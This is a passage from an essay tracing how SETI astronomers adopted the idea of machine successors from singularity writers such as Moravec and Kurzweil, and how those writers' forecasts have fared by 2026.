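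Dick had the most trouble with the third premise. He surveyed theories of how cultures evolve and found none that scholars widely accepted, so he fell back on extrapolating current trends. He added a principle of his own, the Intelligence Principle, which holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution. Under this principle, a society that can make itself more intelligent will do so, or will endanger itself by failing to.

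Dick then turned to Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler for the trends. He quoted Moravec's *Mind Children* on a "postbiological" future and on machines that would match people within the next century and then surpass them. He took a peaceful mechanism for this change from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which people willingly scan their brains and go on living as software. Tipler gave the most definite date, writing in 1994 that people should be able to build a machine as intelligent as a human in about thirty years.

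Dick used these forecasts to set his thresholds. A civilization less than 100 years past the invention of radio or computers would be biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it might be a mixture of people and machines, and after 1,000 years it would almost certainly be artificial. He described the result as applying "the insights of Moravec, Kurzweil, and Tipler among others" to the whole universe.

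The singularity writers' dates matter because a slower transition gives a species more time to destroy itself while it is still biological. Dick cites an estimate by the philosopher John Leslie that humanity has a 70 percent chance of surviving the next five centuries. If every species faces that same risk until it stops being biological, about 93 percent survive a transition of 100 years, 49 percent survive one of 1,000 years, and fewer than 0.1 percent survive one of 10,000 years.

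If the transition takes 100 years and the machines then last a million years, they make up more than 99.9 percent of the civilizations existing at any moment. If the transition takes 10,000 years, they make up only about 36 percent. If the machines last a billion years, they make up most civilizations in both cases. An early date therefore matters to Dick's conclusion unless machine civilizations last extremely long. Leslie expected the danger to fall after the first five centuries, which would also make the date less important.

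Dick thought Moravec and Kurzweil, two of his own sources, might underestimate moral resistance, since replacing the human species would be far more controversial than abortion. He argued that such resistance would weaken over the long term as the Intelligence Principle took effect. That argument depends on the principle, which he did not derive from any tested theory. It is strongest where societies compete, since a united planet that decided against artificial minds would have no rival at home to outcompete it.

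In a popular article, Dick admitted that he had not made the argument "with deductive rigour" and added that nobody has a rigorous argument for the existence of aliens either.

Dick drew on Moravec's robots, Kurzweil's uploaded minds and Tipler's date. His reference list doesn't include de Garis, I. J. Good or Vinge, although Vinge had presented his 1993 essay at a symposium that NASA helped to organize. So the word "singularity" and the intelligence explosion played no visible part in the most careful statement of the astronomers' version.

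### Shostak: a date that "doesn't matter"

In *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, Shostak (2009), an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, used Moravec's chart of how much computing power a fixed sum buys and said that a desktop computer would have as much power as a human brain by 2020. He acknowledged that it might not be able to think unless the software kept up, and added that it "doesn't matter" whether this happens in 2020, 2050 or 2100.

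He made what he called a timescale argument. The brains of human ancestors grew from about one pound three million years ago to two pounds a million years ago and three pounds today. He joked that they can't grow much more because women already have enough trouble giving birth to babies with large heads. His home computer of 1977 ran at one megahertz and his laptop at more than a gigahertz, a thousandfold improvement in about 30 years. He argued that machines improving at this rate will overtake brains very quickly by the standards of evolution.

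Shostak handled the figures loosely, which suggests that his argument depends little on them. He said that desktop computers will match the entire human species 20 years after they match one brain. That takes about 33 doublings, or 49 years at the 18-month pace he used in the same talk. Even at Kurzweil's accelerating pace, it would take about 26 years.

Shostak did rely on an exponential trend for a different forecast, of when radio searches would succeed. Because the searches use digital electronics, he expected their speed to double every 18 months. He calculated that astronomers would find a broadcasting civilization by 2015 if the galaxy contained a couple of million of them, as Carl Sagan had guessed, or by 2027 if it contained 10,000, as Frank Drake had guessed. He bet everyone in his audience a cup of coffee that the search would succeed within two dozen years. His calculation assumed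 that the search would keep getting faster. He expected the Allen Telescope Array to grow from 42 dishes to 350 if the money came, but it has stayed close to its original size.

Over the years, he gave several timelines for thinking machines. In 2010, he told Popular Science that a species probably builds them within a couple of hundred years of inventing radio. Motherboard quotes him as allowing up to 50 years from radio to computers and another 50 to 100 from computers to artificial intelligence. In a remark that IFLScience reprinted, he attributed the mid-century date to "researchers who work in AI" and did not name any singularity writer.

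Journalists often added Kurzweil themselves. In *Electronic E.T.*, Wall reported on a talk Shostak gave in San Francisco in 2016 and cited Kurzweil's date of 2045 to show that strong artificial intelligence might be close. In Wall's account, Shostak then said that it might take until 2100, 2150 or 2250 and that this made no difference. Motherboard described a similar argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider as a twist on a belief that Kurzweil had popularized. Readers of such articles would reasonably think that the astronomers were applying Kurzweil's theory to aliens, even though Shostak's argument did not depend on Kurzweil's date.

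Shostak suggested that astronomers spend a few percent of their search time on places where plentiful energy would suit machines, such as the neighbourhoods of hot young stars or the centre of the galaxy. He also thought they might look along the lines between two such places, in case the machines were sending each other signals.

### Davies and Rees

It is harder to tell where Davies, a physicist, got the idea. Centauri Dreams reports that in *The Eerie Silence* (2010) he expected any civilization people encounter to consist of intelligent machines. Dick lists an earlier book by Davies, *Are We Alone?* (1995), among the works that had already raised the subject. The order of publication therefore rules out Kurzweil's 1999 book as the source, but not Moravec's 1988 book.

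Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, cited Kurzweil mainly as the early end of a range of forecasts. He and the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American, 2023) that Kurzweil and a few other futurists expect artificial intelligence to dominate within a few decades, while others expect it to take centuries. They added that either period is an instant compared with the time evolution needed to produce people. Rees had earlier called scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than science-fiction writers, in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015).

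Rees and Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of living brains, that human brains may already be close to the maximum, and that electronic computers have no such limits. In another article, they suggest that machine intelligence may develop fastest away from the Earth. This is closer to Moravec's robots in space than to Kurzweil's merger of people and machines.

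Rees and Livio disagree with all the singularity writers about what the machines will do next. They argue that electronic minds will not evolve by natural selection, so they need not be aggressive or expansionist, and may lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. That would help to explain why we have not detected any alien signals. But selection can act on anything that copies itself with variations that affect how many copies it makes, so Hanson's 1998 argument still applies.

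Air & Space Magazine's *Reaching the Singularity May be Humanity's Greatest and Last Accomplishment* describes work by a group of authors who expected a singularity to change the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They compared computers' calculating capacity with the number of neurons in the brain and thought the singularity might come as soon as the early 2020s, two decades before Kurzweil's date.

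De Garis had little influence on this literature beyond the word "artilect", which Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, uses in a discussion of Rees's ideas.

### What Kurzweil took from writers on SETI

Kurzweil also drew on Shostak's ideas. In his 2005 book he quotes Shostak's opinion that any extraterrestrial intelligence people detect will probably be "machine intelligence, not biological intelligence like us". Kurzweil adds that the travellers would be civilizations that had merged with their technology, rather than machines sent out by living creatures who had stayed at home. He also cites Shostak's estimate that between 10,000 and a million planets in the Milky Way have civilizations broadcasting by radio, but rejects the view behind it.

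Shostak and Kurzweil disagreed about whether other civilizations exist. Shostak thought the Fermi paradox was a very large conclusion drawn from a very local observation. He compared it to seeing no bears in his backyard and deciding that bears don't exist. The comparison is fair if civilizations leave most places untouched, but in Kurzweil's account they turn every place they reach into a computer.

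Kurzweil quotes Rees, through the complexity theorist James Gardner, on the possibility that the constants of physics are secondary consequences of some deeper theory. He does not cite Rees on machines.

Gardner's own idea is more important to Kurzweil. It builds on the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes produce new universes, each with slightly different constants. Universes that make many black holes have the most offspring, and they tend to suit life because carbon helps to form the large stars that collapse into black holes. Smolin treats life as a by-product of this process, but Gardner proposed that advanced intelligence creates new universes and sets their constants so that life will arise again. Kurzweil cites Gardner's idea and describes it as a combination of Smolin's theory and his own 1999 suggestion that intelligence will decide the fate of the universe.

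Kurzweil tried to connect the two theories by arguing that the ultimate computer is a black hole, because an ideal computer eventually collapses into one as mass is added. A universe good at making black holes would then also be good at making intelligence. But he admitted that most black holes, like most rocks, do no useful computing. Selection for the number of black holes would favour universes full of black holes that do no useful computing, unless an intelligence organized them.

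He also rejected Gardner's picture of a community of minds spread across billions of galaxies, because nobody has seen any evidence of it. Even so, NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, which reprints Dick's 2003 paper, includes a chapter by Gardner alongside chapters by the SETI writers Davies and Shostak. Gardner's chapter is called "The Intelligent Universe", the same title as Kurzweil's 2002 talk.

The Fermi paradox also prompted work on the singularity itself. *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* starts from the paradox and then discusses what a highly developed civilization would look like.

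### Who had the idea first?

Writers on extraterrestrial life were describing machines that would succeed their makers well before Vinge named the singularity. In *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), published when Moravec was still a teenager, Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued that any society that develops highly intelligent automata must accept complete domination by them. The only way to prevent this, they wrote, was to keep the machines distinctly less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals.

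But the idea had little influence. Dick says Shklovskii and Sagan's book, published the same year, completely overshadowed MacGowan and Ordway's. Shklovskii and Sagan's chapter on artificial intelligence was general, and readers found the rest of their book more exciting. For almost forty years afterwards, by Dick's account, SETI concentrated on biological aliens who used radio, partly because astronomers could only search for technology resembling their own.

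SETI did not get the idea of extraterrestrial machines from the singularity writers, and the field had its own reasons for hesitating to use it. But these writers, who built robots and computers for a living, gave Dick a reason to think that the change from biological to machine intelligence happens within centuries of the first radio. Good had offered a date in 1965, and anyone writing about aliens could have used it. By 2003, however, computers had improved for another four decades, and Moravec and Kurzweil had graphed that improvement, which made their forecasts easier to cite than Good's hunch.

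The evidence for borrowing is therefore strong for Dick, moderate for Shostak and weak for Rees, who mentions Kurzweil but doesn't rely on him for his argument. Universe Today's *Is Our Universe Ruled by Artificial Intelligence?* presents the postbiological universe to a popular audience as Dick's idea.

### Why did people want to believe it?

Scholars of religion have offered an explanation for the appeal of Moravec and Kurzweil that does not depend on their evidence. Geraci treats their books as the main examples of the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic pattern that he also found in de Garis. As Geraci and Robinson summarize his argument, the old division between soul and body becomes one between software and hardware, and people can escape slow brains and mortal bodies by uploading their minds into the expanding region of computation that Moravec calls the Mind Fire.

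The order of events is also similar. In some of the ancient texts, a golden age on Earth comes before the end of the world and a new creation. In Moravec's forecast, robots support humanity in comfort for a while before the robots' descendants convert everything into computation. Kurzweil's fifth epoch, on Earth, comes before his sixth, in the universe. *Intelligence is not Artificial* identifies a closer parallel in the Omega Point of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest who imagined evolution leading to a final union of minds. Tipler used the same name for his own theory. Dick took his most definite date for machine intelligence from Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality*, which also predicts the resurrection of the dead.

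Kurzweil had answered this kind of criticism in his 2005 book, responding to the writer George Gilder, who had described his views as a substitute for traditional faith among people who had lost it. Kurzweil replied that he had not been looking for a faith and had come to the larger questions through his practical work on technology trends. He called his position a matter of understanding, and accused traditional religion of "deathist rationalization", meaning that it persuades people death is good.

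His reply is persuasive about how he began, but less so about his conclusions. In the same book he tells Gates that "we need a new religion", based on respect for consciousness and the importance of knowledge, though without a charismatic leader. He also writes that the universe's purpose is to move towards greater intelligence, which a graph of computer prices can't establish.

The media coverage fits Geraci's reading fairly well. If the hope of escaping death drew people to the forecasts, one would expect immortality to appear on the cover of *Time* and the conversion of asteroids to appear only in the book. But people without religious longings also want to avoid death, so an entirely practical appeal would be expected to produce the same coverage.

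The astronomers are a better test of whether the idea depends on a wish for salvation, because their version offers readers almost nothing. Shostak thought people might become the machines' pets, which might not be so bad because they would at least get plenty of sleep. Rees and Livio say the future would be bleak if the machines had no inner life. Dick comes closest to religion when he speculates that the most advanced minds might approach the omniscience people attribute to gods, but he doesn't promise people a place among them. These writers reached a similar conclusion about machine successors without promising salvation, so a wish for it can't be the only reason people find the idea plausible.

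## 2023 to 2026: The forecast dates begin to fall due

Vinge told the NASA symposium in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, a period that ran to the end of March 2023. Two weeks before that date, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could write essays and pass bar exams. But METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that GPT-4 completed only about half of the tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. Vinge died in March 2024, six years before the end of his wider forecast window in 2030.

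By December 2026 enough of the other dates had passed to compare forecasts with results.

| Forecast | Date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a $10 million computer does 10¹³ cps | Before 2010 | Met in 2003 |
| Kurzweil: a supercomputer does 10¹⁶ cps | Early 2010s | Met in 2011 |
| Moravec: a $1,000 computer does 10¹³ cps | 2030 | Met by about 2020 |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
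| De Garis: devices store one bit on one atom | About 2020 | Missed, apart from a laboratory demonstration |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps | About 2020 | Missed |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence within thirty years | March 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence, latest likely date | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: one year's new computers match all human brains | Early 2030s | Open |
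| Moravec: robots with human abilities | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open, with a changed definition |
| Kurzweil: intelligence fills the universe, if light speed is no limit | Before 2200 | Untestable for now |
| Moravec: a region of pure computation spreads through space | None | Untestable for now |

Forecasts of computing power did best. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that did about 10¹³ calculations per second and cost about $5 million. By 2020 a graphics card costing a few hundred dollars could do as much. The forecasts that failed mostly needed something nobody knew how to build. De Garis's hand-held device, for example, needs 10²⁴ atoms working together, each storing a bit. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but they needed a scanning tunnelling microscope and temperatures near absolute zero.

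Vinge had also expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace sooner, as the singularity approached. When he began writing, ideas seemed to take decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. These signs are too vague to check easily. He gave a more specific sign that no singularity was coming, which was that hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, but it kept improving. Today's neural networks, which learn from examples and can't be fully explained by anyone, also fit the biology-like software he named in 1998 as a sign of an approaching singularity.

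### A straight line instead of a rising curve

*The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel to his 2005 book, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005. The economist John Quiggin had noted in a 2005 review that the chip industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. Kurzweil had insisted that progress would continue beyond such plans, and he was right. Quiggin reprinted his review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*.

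But the gain is much smaller than Kurzweil's own formula implied. The curve he fitted in 2005 has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and it gives a 220,000-fold improvement between 2005 and 2023. The real improvement was about a twentieth of that, or one doubling every sixteen months. Kurzweil now gives the same pace, but in 2005 he thought the doubling time had already fallen to about a year.

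Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that the record was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, he puts the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or an average of one every eighteen months. A doubling time of sixteen months is slightly shorter than that average, so there may be some acceleration, but far less than the forecasts in the 2005 book required.

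The difference matters a lot for 2045. Kurzweil originally got that date from the year when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps. Honigmann, reviewing the new book for *The Spectator*, gives 12 million cps per dollar for 2005. Multiplying by 11,200 and by 1,000 gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps for $1,000 in 2023. At one doubling every sixteen months, it takes another 39 doublings to reach 10²⁶, which puts the original milestone at about 2076. (Honigmann's own figure for today is lower, at 48 billion cps per dollar, which would add about two more years.)

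Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate for the human brain from 10¹⁶ cps to 10¹⁴. A brain's worth of computing already cost $1,000 in 2023 by the new estimate, but by the old one it won't fall to that price until about 2031, eleven years later than forecast.

An intermediate milestone shows how much this helps him. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasoning for the early 2030s, when $1,000 was to buy 10¹⁷ cps and the world was to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing:

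10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps

Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each total 10²⁶ cps. On the sixteen-month trend and with the same spending, the computers built in one year reach this total in about 2036. If a brain needs only 10¹⁴ cps, a year's computers match all human brains in about 2027. Moravec's retina argument always supported the lower number, so revising the estimate isn't unreasonable, but it makes the forecast easier to meet.

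### What the 2024 book does with the sixth epoch

Kurzweil keeps all six epochs in the new book. He puts humanity in the fourth and says that passing the Turing test will bring the fifth. The sixth, in which intelligence spreads through the universe, gets one sentence in the chapter that introduces the epochs, where he says that ordinary matter will turn into "computronium", matter organized for the greatest possible density of computation. He gives no date for this, and none of the book's eight chapters is about the fate of the universe. They deal mostly with intelligence, identity, jobs, health and danger.

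A review reposted by Newskira remarks that Kurzweil never has to explain what the sixth epoch means because it is still so far off. Smith writes in *The Singularity is Nearer*, a review for *The Times of Israel*, that intelligence could fill the universe by 2200 if the speed of light is not a limit, which is essentially the 2005 book's forecast.

Kurzweil's definition of the singularity now also implies less computing power. In 2005 he placed it in the year when new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all humanity, or 10³⁵ calculations per second (cps). He now defines it as the point at which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power of their own brains. At 10¹⁴ cps per brain, a millionfold increase for ten billion people comes to 10³⁰ cps, one hundred-thousandth of the old threshold.

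This easier target happens to suit the slower trend. On the straight line, $1,000 will buy a million brains' worth of computing in about 2049, and $10,000 will buy it in about 2045. Kurzweil can therefore keep his date of 2045, at least for the hardware. He would still need a way to connect that computing to people's brains, which he expects tiny robots to provide in the 2030s.

Kurzweil's figure for the gain in intelligence varies by source. Smith quotes a definition from the 2005 book in which human intelligence expands by a factor of trillions. The 2024 book gives a factor of millions, and Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a later podcast, gives a factor of a thousand. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". The vagueness may be innocent, but a forecast date is of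 little use if nobody can say what is supposed to happen on it.

Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, argues that the last of the six epochs conflicts with the laws of physics, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Universe Is About to Wake Up*, the description of a video on the epochs. The description doesn't specify which laws, but the speed of light is the obvious candidate. Kurzweil gave a partial answer in his 2002 talk, where he stressed that getting around the speed of light was "a conjecture at this time", and he still has no better one. Shermer's objection rules out filling the universe by 2200, but Moravec's slower expansion breaks no known law.

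The programmer John Walker reviewed Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, on his website, Fourmilab. He enjoyed the material on wormholes and baby universes but noted that the singularity itself needs only well-understood physics, and he worried that the exotic material would lead readers to dismiss everything else. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had quibbles about faster-than-light travel but found the book thought-provoking and sometimes wise.

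In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess compares Kurzweil with Hegel and Teilhard de Chardin, who also saw history as moving toward a cosmic goal, and concludes that such visions rest on faith. This is a fair criticism of the idea that the universe has a purpose, but less fair of the claim that machines could spread between the stars, which is an engineering question.

### What would count as success in 2029?

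Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. A machine has already passed a short version. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. The test in Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor is much harder, since each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours. Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide its abilities to win, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine.

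Kurzweil has since raised his standard for human-level AI. In the podcast that Lifeboat Foundation summarizes, he says that matching an ordinary person is too easy and that human-level AI means expertise in thousands of fields, combined across disciplines. This makes his 2029 forecast harder to meet, so he hasn't always changed the standard in his own favor. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes his response, from around the start of 2026, to Elon Musk's forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive that year. Kurzweil thought people "really won't be convinced in 2026", but might be in 2027 or 2028.

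Other forecasters' dates have moved closer to his. He says that at a Stanford conference in 2000, about 80 percent of several hundred experts agreed that AGI would come but thought it would take a century. In a 2018 survey, the estimate was about 2060. By May 2022, the forecast on the website Metaculus matched his date of 2029. In July 2026, its forecasters expected a weak form of general AI in August 2028 and a stronger one in October 2032.

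Kurzweil's date of 2029 was thirty years away when he named it and is now three years away, so it is an exception to a popular joke that the field's predictions never get any closer. Shermer told the joke in *In the Year 9595*, after a conference on the singularity at which a computer scientist couldn't get his swarm of small robots to work: "We are 10 years away … and always will be." In 2026 Quiggin said much the same of superhuman AI, with twenty years in place of ten. The joke is a fair criticism of the field as a whole, which has missed plenty of dates.

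Skeptics have sometimes been badly wrong as well. Kurzweil recalls that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, thought machines were at least two decades away from being able to describe the content of an image. The next month, Google demonstrated a system that could do it.

But Kurzweil was partly wrong about the route to human-level software. He had expected it to come from studying the brain, but the breakthroughs came from large neural networks that resemble the brain only loosely. In the new book he explains that these networks can solve problems their designers don't understand. They first needed better hardware. Between 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a discouraging book on simple networks, and Minsky's death in 2016, computing per dollar improved by a factor of about 2.8 billion. So the "complexity brake" that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves described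 may be real without having slowed AI much.

Kurzweil's admirers also cite his forecasting record. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credits him with 86 percent accuracy in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, which promotes a May 2026 event with Kurzweil. The figure appears to come from Kurzweil himself, who in 2010 graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, who had published calculations on reaching other galaxies in 2013, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They judged most of them wrong.

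At least one forecast date has slipped. In 2024 Kurzweil expected longevity escape velocity by 2029, but in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, an account of an interview from about a year later, he says 2032.

### Are machines speeding up their own development?

The clearest trend in AI progress is the length of the tasks that systems can finish. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The figure for GPT-4 was three and a half minutes, so the length doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four to five months.

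METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a system that fails half the time still needs somebody to check its work. The trend shows that AI is improving quickly. It doesn't show how much of the improvement AI itself is responsible for, because it would look the same if people had caused all of it by spending more money and building bigger computers.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

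Both findings can easily be true. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, machines would have to do half the work. Even a doubled pace would not be an intelligence explosion if the speedup died out, like the weaker of Yudkowsky's chain reactions. But a share that grows from 1 to 26 percent in six months could pass half quite soon.

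A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute puts AGI about two decades later than Kurzweil does. In June 2026 it reported a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Its definition is demanding, since the machine has to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI comes before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that recent results suggest its experts are underestimating progress, so 2050 may be too late.

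### From better AI to computers among the stars

None of this evidence tests whether intelligence will fill the solar system, let alone the galaxy. Suppose someone puts the chance of superhuman machines at 30 percent, the chance that those machines would convert the solar system at 20 percent, and the chance that they would then spread to other stars at 50 percent. The chance of all three happening is 3 percent. If progress in AI raises the first figure to 90 percent, the combined chance rises to 9 percent. The second and third figures haven't changed, and they are now the main reason for doubt.

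Progress on those later steps has been much slower. Quiggin complained in 2005 that technology outside computing had slowed to a crawl. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's time. Rockets have improved more, with the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falling twentyfold, from roughly $54,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $3,000 on SpaceX's Falcon 9. But computing has improved 11,200-fold since 2005 alone.

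Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the fastest object leaving the solar system. At 17 kilometres a second, it would need about 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes would have to travel almost 9,000 times as fast. Nobody has built a factory that can make all its own parts from raw rock, and every version of the expansion depends on one.

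Kurzweil would reply that superhuman machines will solve such problems. They might well help, since a shortage of good engineers is one of the obstacles. But however fast the machines think, they will still have to wait for metal to melt and for test flights to finish, and some of the problems may have no solution. The first real evidence would be something like a mine on the Moon that makes copies of its own equipment.

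### Today's Cosmists and their critics

De Garis gave a long interview to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that appeared in June 2026. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), he treats current AI systems almost as intellectual companions. He still both admires and fears the prospect of artilects, and he doubts that people can keep control of self-improving machines. He also still expects the decision about whether to build artilects to dominate the century's politics.

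The people who now sound most like his Cosmists call themselves effective accelerationists. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start the movement online in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Its founders argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use ever more energy, and that civilization should follow this tendency by moving up Kardashev's scale. They say they have no particular loyalty to biological life. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen praised them in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which also invokes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

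The thermodynamic argument has the same gap as the Cosmists' "big picture". Even if physics favours systems that use more energy, that is no reason to want them, just as the fact that physics favours rust is no reason to want rust.

Elon Musk has made the idea of spreading intelligence through space part of a business plan. When SpaceX announced its takeover of his AI company xAI in February 2026, it spoke of scaling up to make a "sentient sun" and carrying consciousness to the stars. SpaceX wanted to put up to a million satellites into orbit as data centres, and called this a first step towards a Kardashev type II civilization. It estimated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing each year.

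This would be a very small first step. At 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would need 4 × 10¹⁵ years, about 300,000 times the age of the universe, to use the Sun's whole output. If the capacity doubled every year instead, it would take only 52 years, but no launch company could keep that up from Earth. Sustaining that growth would require Moravec's self-copying machines and something like the dismantling of Mercury. The commercial success or failure of orbital data centres would therefore be little evidence for or against the sentient sun.

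Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, attacks this outlook in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that its believers mistake temporary exponential trends for laws and badly underestimate how hostile space is. Mars, for example, is less habitable than Earth was even on the day the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit.

He is right about the trends. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If that grew by 3 percent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in roughly a thousand years and the Milky Way's in under two thousand, far too soon for anything to have crossed the galaxy, so the growth has to slow at some point. His argument about Mars is strong against human colonies but weaker against Moravec's robots, which need neither air nor soil. Slower growth also doesn't rule out expansion over millions of years.

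In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) criticize the beliefs behind the race to build AGI. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, cosmism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the promise of a vast future among the stars helps companies excuse harm to people alive now. They would rather developers built task-specific systems, which engineers can properly test.

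James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2023. They objected that the acronym lumps together people with very different politics and resembles a conspiracy theory. The disagreements are large, since Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of powerful AI and the accelerationists want to speed it up. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. But Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about how people use the idea. If people count a future population of trillions, even a tiny chance of bringing it about can seem to outweigh almost any harm today, much as one artilect outweighed humanity in de Garis's arithmetic.
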